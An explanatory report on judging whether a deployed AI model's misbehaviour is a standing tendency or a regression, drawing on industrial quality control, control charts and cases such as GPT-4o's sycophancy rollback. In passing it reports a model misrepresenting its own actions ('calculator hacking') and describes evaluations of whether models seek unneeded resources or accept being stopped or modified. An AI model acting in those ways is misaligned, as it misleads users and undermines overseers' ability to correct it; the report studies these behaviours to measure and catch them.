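# Chronic Tendency or Acute Regression: Judging Whether a Deployed AI Model's Behaviour Needs Intervention

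## What can change in a deployed model, and how its behaviour is counted

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A deployed model is one that people already use, through a chat product such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other companies' software send it requests. Deployed models misbehave in ordinary ways, such as flattering users, inventing facts, refusing harmless requests or breaking code. When enough users complain, the developer can leave the system alone, patch it, or replace it with an earlier version, which engineers call a rollback.

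Developers often have to choose within days and with little evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company monitored usage and feedback for two days, patched ChatGPT's standing instructions late on Sunday night, and began a full rollback on Monday. It
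went through all three options in about four days. Whether an option suits a given complaint depends on what has changed in the system and how often the behaviour occurs.

### The layers behind a reply

The deepest layer is the weights, the learned numbers (hundreds of billions of them in a large model) that turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next token. Training sets them in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model that can continue almost any document but has no consistent way of behaving as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI then trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training process adjusts the weights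 to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. How much each signal counts relative to the others shapes how the finished model behaves.

The resulting behaviour is not written down as rules, so nobody can simply delete one bad habit from the weights. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, compared fine-tuning to gene editing because a change with one aim can have effects elsewhere. The weights don't change during use, so if a model behaves differently on Tuesday than it did on Monday, either someone altered part of the system or users began to ask it for different things.

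Only the developer can change the weights of a closed model, and producing new weights takes time. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. Restoring old weights is much faster because the developer still has them. The GPT-4o rollback still took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in plain language, that the operator places before the user's text. OpenAI is the operator for ChatGPT. A company that builds its own product on an API writes its own instructions, sometimes called a developer prompt. An operator can edit these the same day, and the effect can be very large. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, put eight current models through simulated conversations with a persistent user and varied the system prompt without changing the weights. An instruction to prioritise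 accuracy cut the share of conversations with a sycophantic failure from 64.4% to 7.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 27.4% to 3.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But in a second set of conversations, which tested whether the model properly acknowledged what the user had shared, the same instruction raised Gemini's failures from 5.5% to 41.8%.

The harness is the product code around the model. It controls which earlier messages, files and tool results reach the model, which tools the model can call, and how long it works. The product's developers can change the harness in an ordinary software release. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI made background compaction (condensing the earlier part of a long session) the default in its service for building agents, according to its *Changelog*. Harness design can affect a model's honesty as well as its usefulness. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic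 Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compares single-turn answers with answers from set-ups that add feedback loops and chances to reconsider. In one of those set-ups, sycophancy rose by an average of 12.8 percentage points across six models, and accuracy fell by 6.3 points.

The serving stack, below the harness, is the hardware and software that run the weights and choose each output token. The model's developer runs this stack, sometimes with a cloud company. Anthropic, for example, serves its Claude models on three families of chip, through its own API and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Engineers adjust this layer for speed and capacity, and users should not notice. When an adjustment goes wrong, the result can look like a change in the model. In August 2025 a misconfiguration put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions, according to Anthropic's *A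 postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Engineers can undo a bad deployment quickly once they have found it, but a fix may spread slowly. Anthropic deployed the fix for a separate routing fault on 4 September, and it reached the last cloud platform on 18 September.

The last layer comes from the user. The model receives everything earlier in the conversation as input, along with any memory the product carries over from past conversations, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers from the same system. Users change this layer with every message. A developer can decide what the product remembers but has little control over what people type. OpenAI has seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

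### Why an unchanged name does not mean an unchanged model

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot. In January 2026, OpenAI moved the alias "gpt-realtime-mini" from an October 2025 snapshot to a December 2025 one. Software that used the alias then got a different model, and developers who wanted the old one had to specify its date.

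Providers often change the model behind some aliases. OpenAI introduced "chat-latest" on 5 May 2026 as a pointer to the newest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and had updated it five times by 24 November. From August, OpenAI described the alias as pointing to the latest model available to paying ChatGPT subscribers, so the kind of model behind it may also have changed. Google gives two weeks' notice by email before it swaps the model behind one of its "latest" aliases, and the replacement can be an experimental release. A model can also change while its product name stays the same, as when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026.

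Anthropic has a stricter policy. From the Claude 4.6 generation onward, every model ID is a snapshot, and the company commits in *Model IDs and versioning* not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing ID. It also warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the weights can change. If a previously stable ID starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause. OpenAI made a change of this kind on 25 September 2026, when it fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both released on 22 September, since at least their early days. It kept both model names and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations.

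In March and June 2023, three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley asked GPT-4 whether each of the same 500 numbers was prime. All of them were. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% of the time in June, Scientific American reported. Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton, doubted that the model had lost any skill, since a model that had only switched its default answer from yes to no would show the same drop. If he was right, GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but its apparent loss of ability came from using only prime numbers in the test.

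A deployed model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour across OpenAI's GPT-5-series releases. For the typical category, the rate varied more during a single release's deployment than between one release and the next, though the reverse was true for the categories that changed most. The researchers caution that system-prompt updates and other adjustments during each deployment confound the comparison. A customer who sees only the release name would still experience the effects of those adjustments as changes in the same model.

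Snapshots are also temporary. OpenAI regularly retires older models, with minimum notice periods that it can shorten for safety or compliance reasons, as OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out. After that, outsiders can no longer measure how the old version behaved and have to rely on whatever someone recorded while it was available.

### From a behaviour to a rate

A hundred complaints show that a behaviour occurs, but they are little help in estimating how often. To get a rate, an evaluator defines the behaviour, samples real or simulated conversations, has a grader mark each one, and divides the number of hits by the number of items graded. The grader is frequently another language model following written instructions. Williams and colleagues used such graders and froze their instructions before release so that figures from before and after would be comparable. One category was "calculator hacking",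 in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They had predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and found 35.2 in live use, a gap they attribute mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A rate depends on the conditions in which it is measured and on the mix of requests, so school holidays or a popular new tool can change it while every layer of the system stays the same.

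Rare behaviours are also hard to count because false positives can outnumber real cases. Suppose a fault occurs in one reply out of 10,000 and the grader is right 99% of the time. Among 10,000 replies, it will probably catch the one real case but also wrongly flag about 100 others. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this problem to medical testing for rare diseases, and adds that small differences in method can change such figures considerably.

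A rate also depends on its denominator, the number that the hits are divided by. Williams and colleagues' graders each looked only at the last assistant reply, so they measured a rate per reply and did not count faults earlier in the conversation. Other evaluators count conversations, users or weeks. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. (These figures count distress among users, not faults in the model.) The first figure is seven times the second, although both describe the same traffic. For suicide, the company gave 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, but these figures differ in their numerators as well as their denominators, because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the message figure includes implicit signs and ideation.

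Converting one kind of rate into another requires assumptions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) turns OpenAI's 0.15% of weekly users into an estimate of monthly conversations, with the caveats that one user may have several such conversations and that a conversation lasting more than a week may be counted more than once. For coding agents, another unit is the trajectory, the record of an agent's session up to a given step. In *Wink* (2026), about 29% of trajectories contained some misbehaviour. That is far higher than 35 in 100,000, but a trajectory gives an agent many chances to fail, and the categories include problems as mundane as a failed tool call.

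The arithmetic for a simple case is short. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each reply, and replies are independent of one another, the probability that it occurs at least once in *n* replies is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1% and a conversation has 30 replies, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3%. For someone who has ten such conversations in a week, or 300 replies, the chance is about 26%. A developer could truthfully say that the same model fails in a thousandth of replies, in 3% of conversations, or for a quarter of its heavy users every week.

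Independence means that a bad reply doesn't change the chance that the next one is bad, but replies in the same conversation often aren't independent. At the opposite extreme, the average is still 0.1% per reply, but each conversation goes wrong in either all 30 replies or none. Then only 0.1% of conversations contain the behaviour, and each affected user gets 30 bad replies. Most real systems presumably fall somewhere between. The rate per conversation therefore can't be calculated from the rate per reply alone and has to be measured by counting conversations.

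This dependence arises partly because each new reply takes the earlier ones as input. Once a model has agreed with a false claim, that agreement is part of the text it continues. Pressure from users also contributes. Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94% of the sycophantic failures their grader cited came after the first reply. However, their conversations had five replies, so an even spread would have put 80% there, and they designed the simulated users to apply pressure. The build-up is therefore real but smaller than the 94% suggests. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports a similar pattern for medical questions, with sycophancy in 6.99% of responses in multi-turn conversations against 2.53% in single-turn ones. The difference held for four of the five models. Tests made up of single questions will therefore tend to understate the sycophancy people meet in long conversations.

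Faults in the serving stack also affect some users more than others. The routing fault at Anthropic in 2025 affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour, but about 30% of the people using its coding product in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again with the next one. Some users had problems for two weeks while others noticed nothing, so the company received contradictory reports.

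Dependence also means that a large sample can hold less information than its size suggests. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) estimates that for measures which accumulate over a conversation, the effective number of observations is 27 times smaller than the number of turns. That is close to a worst case, because a running total is bound to resemble its previous value. A yes-or-no mark on each reply should be less affected. The standard remedy is the clustered standard error, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies to groups of related test questions. Answers in a group count as separate observations if they are unrelated and as a single observation if they are perfectly correlated. The same reasoning applies to replies within a conversation.

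### Time course and the four criteria

In medicine, an acute illness comes on suddenly, and a chronic one persists. The terms describe an illness's time course, not its danger. A cold is acute, while high blood pressure is chronic and can kill. In a deployed model, the chronic problem is a standing tendency, and the acute one is a regression from the system's own earlier level.

A developer cannot decide what to do from the time course alone. Four other considerations matter, and no accepted standard combines them. Pervasiveness is how many domains, languages, user groups and products show the behaviour. Severity is how bad the harm is when the behaviour occurs, and a developer has to consider it together with the number of people affected. The location of the cause is the layer where the fault arises, which may be the weights, the prompt, the harness, the serving stack or the user's own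 context. Proportionality is whether the response, anywhere from doing nothing to withdrawing the model, fits the harm and the cause without doing more damage than the problem.

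## What makes a problem a tendency or a regression

A tendency is a behaviour that occurs at a roughly steady rate over a long period or across several releases. If a model invents a citation in about 2% of its replies on the same test in March, June and September, it has a tendency to invent citations. A regression is a worsening from the system's own earlier level that began at an identifiable time. If the rate was 2% until 9 June and has been 4% since, the model has regressed from a baseline of 2%.

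Let *p*ₜ be the true rate of the behaviour in period *t*. The behaviour is a tendency if *p*ₜ equals some constant *p*₀ > 0 in every period, and a regression if *p*ₜ equals *p*₀ until some date and is higher afterwards. The evaluator has to measure the behaviour in the same way throughout.

Like the medical terms "chronic" and "acute", the definitions of a tendency and a regression don't depend on how harmful the problem is. They also don't depend on how other models behave. A model that invents citations in 4% of replies, while its rivals do so in 1%, has regressed only if it used to invent them less often. A regression can also last for months if nobody fixes it.

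An evaluator can only estimate the true rate from a count in a sample, and that count varies from day to day by chance. Manufacturers faced the same problem a century ago, and the definitions of tendency and regression both adapt their solution to language models. This use of it is not an established standard in AI.

### Where the distinction comes from

In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, asks the reader to write the letter *a* over and over. However hard you try, your letters differ from one another, but they vary within a range that makes them recognisably yours. Shewhart called a phenomenon "controlled" when past experience lets us predict, within limits, how it will vary in future. A controlled phenomenon varies because of a constant system of chance causes, which are too many and too small to trace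 one by one. He called causes outside that system "assignable", because experience had shown that engineers could find and remove them.

As engineers tracked down and removed assignable causes, the average share of defective items across about thirty kinds of telephone part fell from 1.4% in 1923–24 to 0.8% in 1926. But Shewhart thought that once only chance causes remain, a manufacturer generally can't improve much further at reasonable cost without changing a major part of the process, such as the materials or the design. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to such a change is usually new training.

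The statistician W. Edwards Deming renamed Shewhart's two kinds of cause "common" and "special" and distinguished who should deal with each. *Three Experts on Quality Management* (Suarez, 1992) explains that Deming held that common causes come from the system itself, for example from a poor design, so only the people who manage the system can remove them. Special causes are local, and a worker or supervisor close to the problem can usually find them. In a deployed model, an engineer on call can undo a bad configuration change but cannot remove a habit that training put into the weights.

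Joseph Juran, a quality consultant, distinguished chronic problems from sporadic ones. Goldman describes Juran's best-known diagram in *More About the Juran Trilogy*, written for the firm that carries Juran's name. In the diagram, a factory has to redo more than 20% of its work, week after week. Then a power failure or a human error pushes the figure above 40%. Staff rush in and bring it back to about 20%, which Juran counted as control. Reducing the 20% itself takes a separate project to find and remove the root causes, which he called improvement.

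These vocabularies overlap only partly. Common causes explain why results scatter around a level, whereas a tendency is the level itself. A factory that wastes 20% of its work every week is controlled in Shewhart's sense, even though it is wasteful. Juran's chronic problem is therefore the closest match for a tendency.

A steady problem can also have a particular cause. Shewhart separately considered systems that aren't changing but are dominated by one cause. His example was a piece of apparatus made of two parts welded together, whose hardness varied too much. The parts came from different sources, so their hardness should have been unrelated, but across 59 pieces the correlation was 0.51, well above the 0.39 he would have attributed to chance. The parts had only the heat treatment after welding in common, and later studies confirmed that it was responsible, although nothing had gone wrong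 on any particular date. Similarly, a line that has been in a chatbot's system prompt since launch could cause a steady problem, and a developer could find it by ablation, which means removing the line and measuring again.

### A control chart for a proportion

Shewhart's tool for telling the two kinds of variation apart was the control chart, a plot of results over time with a limit drawn on either side of the expected level. For a proportion, such as the share of replies that contain a fault, University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the limits as

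*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the baseline rate and *n* is the number of items in each sample. The square root is the standard deviation of the sampled proportion, or "sigma", which measures how far it typically strays from *p* by chance.

Suppose a developer grades 1,000 randomly chosen replies a day and the baseline is 2%. The standard deviation is √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points, so limits three standard deviations from the baseline are about 0.7% and 3.3%. A day at 3% is within the limits and is not a signal, even though the rate is 50% above the baseline. If nothing has changed, a rate of 3% or more will still occur on about one day in 50. Chance alone would produce a rate of 4% or more on only about one day in 20,000, so a day at 4%, which is outside the limits, is a signal. A day below 0.7% is also a signal, and may reflect a real improvement or a broken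 grader.

Three standard deviations is a convention. Statistical theory guarantees only that at least eight-ninths of results will fall within them, whatever the shape of the distribution. For a roughly bell-shaped distribution like this one, the figure is 99.7%, so the developer should expect about one false alarm a year. Shewhart acknowledged that mathematics could not determine the number. Engineers look for problems that don't exist if the limits are too tight and miss real ones if they are too wide, and experience suggested that three was an economic compromise.

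The same percentage can be a signal in one sample and not in another. Shewhart's book compares a year of inspections for two types of apparatus. Inspectors examined about 480 pieces of type A a month and found 1.1% defective on average. The May figure of 3.0% fell outside the limits. They examined only about 150 pieces of type B a month and found just under 1% defective on average. The February figure for type B was also 3.0%, but it fell within the limits because percentages from smaller samples vary more.

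The rate can change without producing a signal on a given day. If the true rate in the 1,000-reply example rose to 3% and stayed there, only about one day in four would cross the upper limit. Two weeks at 3% deserve a reaction, even though a single day does not. Analysts catch shifts like this with extra rules that flag patterns, such as a long run of days on the same side of the baseline. NCSS's *P Charts* warns that these rules also produce more false alarms, especially when analysts use several at once.

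The formula also assumes that replies are independent. If 1,000 replies clustered in conversations carry only as much information as 250 independent ones, the standard deviation doubles, the upper limit rises to about 4.7%, and the day at 4% is no longer a signal. For very rare faults, a single case can exceed the upper limit. With a baseline of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and a daily sample of 1,000, the chart would raise an alarm about six times a year even if the tendency were steady, so the developer needs a much larger sample or a longer period.

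### Tampering

Deming used a simple experiment to show what happens when people react to ordinary variation. As the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops a marble through a funnel onto a sheet of paper, trying to get it to stop as close as possible to a target on the paper. The marble rolls a little differently each time. Advantive's *Statistical Process Control 101* sets out Deming's rules for moving the funnel between drops. The best rule is to aim the funnel at the target and then leave it alone. Another, which many people find natural, is to move the funnel after each drop to compensate for the last miss.

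Compensating makes the results worse. Suppose the first marble stops 3 cm to the right of the target by chance, so the experimenter moves the funnel 3 cm to the left. If the next marble rolls 2 cm to the left by chance, it misses by 5 cm instead of 2. After each adjustment, the funnel is off target by the last chance error with its sign reversed, so each miss equals the new error minus the previous one. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², the misses have variance 2σ². The typical miss grows by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

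Deming called this tampering. The University of Alberta's *The Funnel Experiment* defines it as making harmful changes in reaction to chance events. In *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* (2018), student volunteers ran a process first as it was and then with interventions. Reacting to common causes as if they were special increased variation and made unacceptable output more likely.

A developer would be tampering if it added a stern line to the system prompt after a day with a 3% failure rate and removed it after a day at 1%, when the baseline was 2% all along. A prompt edit doesn't shift a failure rate as precisely as a hand shifts a funnel, so the 41% figure doesn't apply here. But each edit changes the system and can do damage elsewhere, as the accuracy instruction in Pulipaka and colleagues' test did with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

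Tampering also leads people to draw the wrong conclusions about what works. The day after an unusually bad one is likely to be better whatever anyone does, so a prompt edit made in between appears to have worked. Nobody then wants to remove it, and over time the prompt fills up with lines that may never have had any effect.

A bad tendency can still need fixing. A model that gives dangerous medical advice in a steady 2% of replies plainly needs work, even though it will never trigger its own control chart. According to the University of Alberta, improving a stable process requires a fundamental change in the process. The developer should try to lower the long-run rate rather than react to yesterday's figure, and should compare enough days before and after the change to know whether the rate moved.

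### Two ways to get it wrong

According to Suarez, Deming thought that managers who confuse common and special causes increase variation and costs. With a deployed model, the same confusion leads to two typical mistakes.

One mistake is to roll back a tendency. Suppose the current version of a model invents citations in 2% of replies, as the two versions before it did. If a news story about invented citations prompts many complaints and the developer restores the previous version, the rate will still be 2%, and users will lose whatever the newer version did better. The developer may not notice that the rollback failed, because complaints will probably fall anyway once the story is old. A rollback can only return a system to an earlier level, like the staff in Juran's diagram who bring waste back down to 20%, so it helps only if the earlier level was acceptable.

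The opposite mistake is to accept a regression as normal, which can happen unintentionally through the way the baseline is set. According to University of Minnesota Morris, an analyst can either calculate limits from the data, which suits a first study of a process, or monitor the process against a standard fixed in advance. Suppose the fault rate was 2% for thirty days and 4% for the next thirty, and the analyst calculates limits from all sixty. The average is 3% and the limits are 1.4% and 4.6%. Typical days from both months fall within these limits, which hides the regression. With a fixed standard of 2%, about six out of seven days in the second month would have raised an alarm.

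Which mistake is worse depends on the behaviour and on the consequences of a false alarm. Shewhart accepted that the economic limits might differ from one quality to another, but he recommended a single rule for practical reasons. With a model, there is a good case for setting different limits for different behaviours. A developer watching for encouragement of self-harm might sensibly use two standard deviations instead of three and accept a false alarm about every three weeks. That rate is tolerable if an alarm leads to an investigation, but too high if every alarm leads to a rollback.

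A developer can also make both mistakes about the same incident when a regression worsens an existing tendency, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Some faults grow slowly over several releases, as did a habit of mentioning goblins in OpenAI's models. Suppose four successive releases invent citations in 2.0%, 2.5%, 3.0% and 3.5% of 1,000 sampled replies. Each figure is inside the three-sigma limits around its predecessor, so a developer that compares each release only with the one before will pass all of them. But 3.5% is outside the limits around the original 2.0%. This is best treated as a regression that happened in stages. It has no single date of onset, but its starting level and the interval in which it grew are enough to rule out a steady rate. A developer can catch this growth by comparing every release with a fixed, old baseline as well as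 with its predecessor. The remedy is harder to choose than in a sudden regression, because rolling back one release would remove only a small part of the growth.

An intermittent fault can look like a tendency or a regression, depending on the period over which the evaluator counts failures. For example, a serving fault might raise the failure rate from 2% to 10% for two hours every evening, when traffic is heaviest. If the evaluator samples evenly around the clock, the daily average would be about 2.7%, which is steady and within the limits. An hourly chart with enough replies in each hour would show a sharp rise and fall every day.

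Shewhart's colleagues used his method to test a new insulating material. They took 204 measurements in order and averaged them in groups of four, because larger groups would have hidden any day-to-day changes in conditions. Several averages fell outside the limits. The researchers removed the causes they found and measured again, and this time every average fell inside. For an intermittent fault in a model, it helps to know when the evening episodes began. The model has a tendency that depends on load if they have happened since launch, but a regression if they began after an update in June, even if it works normally most of the day.

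A model's overall error rate can rise because its users have changed, even if the model hasn't. Suppose a model has always made a certain error in 1% of English conversations and 6% of Swahili ones. When Swahili speakers are a fifth of the users, the overall rate is 2%. If the product becomes popular in East Africa and their share rises to three-fifths, the overall rate is 4%. The control chart is right to raise an alarm, because the mix of users has changed, but a rollback would achieve nothing, because no layer of the developer's system has changed.

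Analysts can find out by splitting the data. Shewhart describes measurements of 7,686 pieces of apparatus from eight shops, which arrived in one batch and formed a smooth curve that looked ordinary. A statistical test suggested that something was wrong, and the trouble became clear once analysts separated the shops. In the Swahili case, splitting by language would show that the rate had stayed flat in both groups, so the fault is a tendency that new users have exposed. It still deserves more attention than before, because the share of users who face the 6% rate has tripled, and a fault that the developer tolerated when it affected few people may no longer be tolerable.

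The norm can also change while the behaviour stays the same. A developer may decide that a chatbot that gives confident legal advice should now refer people to a lawyer. If the developer rewrites the grader's instructions to match, the measured failure rate could rise from 2% to 15% without any change in the replies. This is not a regression, because the definition requires the same measurement before and after. To check, the developer can apply the new instructions to stored replies from before the change. If those also fail 15% of the time, the behaviour is a tendency that predates the new rule.

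Graders can cause false regressions by accident too. Shewhart's test indicated a problem in 1,528 measurements of the sapwood in chestnut telephone poles. Two of the causes were that the men measuring it favoured even numbers and had not allowed for the wood samples shrinking. A language model that grades other models can also have quirks, and a new version of the grader can introduce new ones.

### Whether an accepted tendency is a defect

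If a behaviour has been there from the beginning, the developer knows about it, and users seem content, one can reasonably deny that it is a defect. Philip Crosby, the third expert Suarez compares, defined quality as conformance to requirements, so a product is defective only if it fails to meet an agreed requirement. A chatbot that ends most answers with an offer of further help has a tendency that some people find irritating, but if the developer intended it and users don't mind, there is nothing to repair. This view is also practical, because every language model has countless habits that occur at some steady rate, and a developer that treated them all as faults would never finish fixing them.

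The opposing argument is that people may accept a problem only because they have got used to it. In Juran's diagram the 20% waste persists for this reason, and Goldman writes that it continues until the organisation decides to look for the root causes. Accepting the waste did not reduce its cost. Donald Wheeler, a consultant on statistical process control, saw a further danger in relying on an acceptable level. His *Two Definitions of Trouble* (2009) describes manufacturers who judged themselves only by whether their share of bad items was acceptable, and who swung between "benign neglect" and "intense panic" as it drifted in and out of range.

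Juran's test of quality was fitness for use, and he counted anyone the product affects as a customer. This matters for language models because the person who accepts a behaviour isn't always the person it harms. A manager may be happy with a model that writes harsh performance reviews while the employees are not. Even when the user is the one harmed, their acceptance can be weak evidence that the behaviour is fit for use, because the fault itself can help to produce that acceptance. People tend to like flattery, and they often don't find out that a citation was invented.

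A behaviour should be left alone if the people it affects accept it, know how often it occurs, and bear its consequences themselves. This applies to offers of further help and to most questions of tone and format. It doesn't apply to sycophancy or invented facts, where the developer needs a standard other than user satisfaction. Regressions need the same standard, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% can be real and still leave the model well within the limits everyone had agreed to.

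## Telling a real change from noise

A control chart needs a steady stream of graded replies from one system. Evaluators often have much less, perhaps one set of results from each of two versions, or from each of two months under the same model name, and they have to decide whether the difference is real. Outsiders are nearly always in this position because they can't see what the provider changed.

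### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

The prime-number test that seemed to show GPT-4 collapsing came from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks that included mathematics, sensitive questions, coding and medical exam questions. The first test used only primes. A revised version of the paper added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half the numbers were now prime, so a model could score about 50% by calling every number composite, and the June GPT-4 did almost exactly that. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

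The prompt asked for step-by-step work. GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March and about four in June, when it skipped the steps and answered only yes or no. Asking for the steps raised its accuracy by 24.4 percentage points over a plain question in March but made almost no difference in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?*, replied that a change in behaviour doesn't necessarily mean a loss of capability. A capability is something a model can do if prompted in the right way, and it comes from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat. Behaviour is what the model does in response to a particular prompt, and developers change it regularly through fine-tuning. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the snapshots on their own set of 500 composite numbers, excluding any with a factor below 30 so that the model couldn't get the answer from the last digit.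 GPT-4 had switched from almost always answering "prime" in March to almost always answering "composite" in June. In one March transcript, it listed every divisor it needed to check, then said the number was prime without checking any of them.

The two sets of results look inconsistent, since a model that always guesses "prime" can't score 84% on a balanced test. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. If the March version was right about nearly all the primes, it must also have been right about roughly 70% of these composites. It could spot an even number or a final 5 when it wrote out its steps. The June version didn't write out its steps, so it got even these easy cases wrong.

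The coding result had a similar weakness. The June version tended to add text around its code, and the test counted an answer as a success only if it ran unedited. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

GPT-4 did regress on these tests by the definition used here, which concerns behaviour under a fixed measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a lost capability, since prompts and software built around the old behaviour may stop working. The distinction between behaviour and capability matters more when choosing a remedy, because a new prompt may be enough to restore a behaviour, while only different weights will restore a lost capability. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed prompt sensitivity among the hard problems of evaluation, because a result may reflect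 the evaluator's prompt rather than anything intrinsic to the model.

Two snapshots also can't show how a change unfolded. *ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT over several months and found that its performance changed in steps, with stable stretches between them. Its score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April, then held fairly steady until another shift between June and July. One would expect a step like this after an update, but someone who tested only in March and July could not have told it from a slow decline.

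### Checking the measurement first

The drop on prime numbers was too large to be chance. Most suspected regressions are smaller, so the evaluator needs to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adapts the method laboratories use to check a scale. Before trusting a scale, a laboratory weighs the same object twice, tests it with known weights, and states the smallest difference it can detect.

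Kaplan, who teaches computer science at Stanford, tested two small models whose weights anyone can download. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers directly. He gave them three batteries of questions:

- **Self-interest:** whether the model declines extra resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't need (30 questions, each in six wordings).
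- **Oversight acceptance:** whether it accepts being stopped or modified (30 questions, each in six wordings).
- **Harmful requests:** whether it refuses clearly harmful requests (35 questions from a public benchmark, in one wording each).

A third model labelled each reply as aligned or not. Hedged answers counted as not aligned. When a reply took a clear position, the model's label matched that of the reviewers (Kaplan himself and an AI assistant) 96% of the time.

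The first check is a null test, which compares a model with itself. Every version of each model answered every question twice, so the true difference was zero. On self-interest, the measured difference was still typically about 3 percentage points. A 3-point worsening reported without a null test might therefore be noise. Kaplan also calculated a 95% confidence interval for each difference, a range that should miss the true value only one time in 20. The interval excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions tested, as expected by chance.

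The second check is to train models on known amounts of harmful data. Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all, keeping the amount of training the same. He then compared each version with one trained only on correct advice. Comparing them with the original model would have wrongly attributed some effects of fine-tuning itself to the harmful advice. In exploratory tests with small samples, fine-tuning on correct medical advice lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points, and Qwen's by 31 points with its reasoning switched off.

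Kaplan also gave both versions the same questions and compared them question by question. A model might give the aligned answer to one question 99% of the time and to another 60%, so if the two versions got different questions, one might do worse only because its questions were harder. Pairing the questions removes that source of noise. The six wordings of a question are not independent evidence, so he calculated his intervals by repeatedly resampling whole questions.

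Most of the remaining noise came from the models' own randomness. The grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, so extra questions would improve precision more than a better grader would.

The third check is to state the smallest change the test can reliably detect. A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real change of about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions, Kaplan could detect a shift of about 3 points on self-interest for Qwen with reasoning on, which answered very consistently, but the shift had to be 6.5 to 11 points for Llama or for Qwen with reasoning off. On the harmful-request battery, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points, so a developer that used it to approve an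 update could miss a 10-point fall in refusals.

"No significant change" can therefore mean either that nothing changed or that the test was too weak to tell. An equivalence bound separates the two. It is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. (The interval is 90% because the evaluator tests two claims at 5% each, that the change is not above the range and that it is not below it.) If the interval runs from −2 to +1 points, the bound is ±2, and a developer that can tolerate 5 points has good evidence that the versions are close enough. If it runs from −9 to +4, the test has shown very little. Kaplan used 5 points as his reference but calculated the bounds after the experiments. A developer should choose its limit before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick one that the new version passes.

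### From 0.4% to 0.9%

Serious faults are usually rare, and rare faults need much larger samples. Kaplan gives the example of a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. The rate has more than doubled, which sounds alarming. The number of independent answers needed from each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

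where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the 5% level and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The first term comes to about 7.85. The expression in square brackets is 0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991, or about 0.0129, and the squared difference is 0.000025. The result is about 4,050 answers per version, or 8,100 in all. At that size the evaluator would expect about 16 bad answers from the old version and 36 from the new one.

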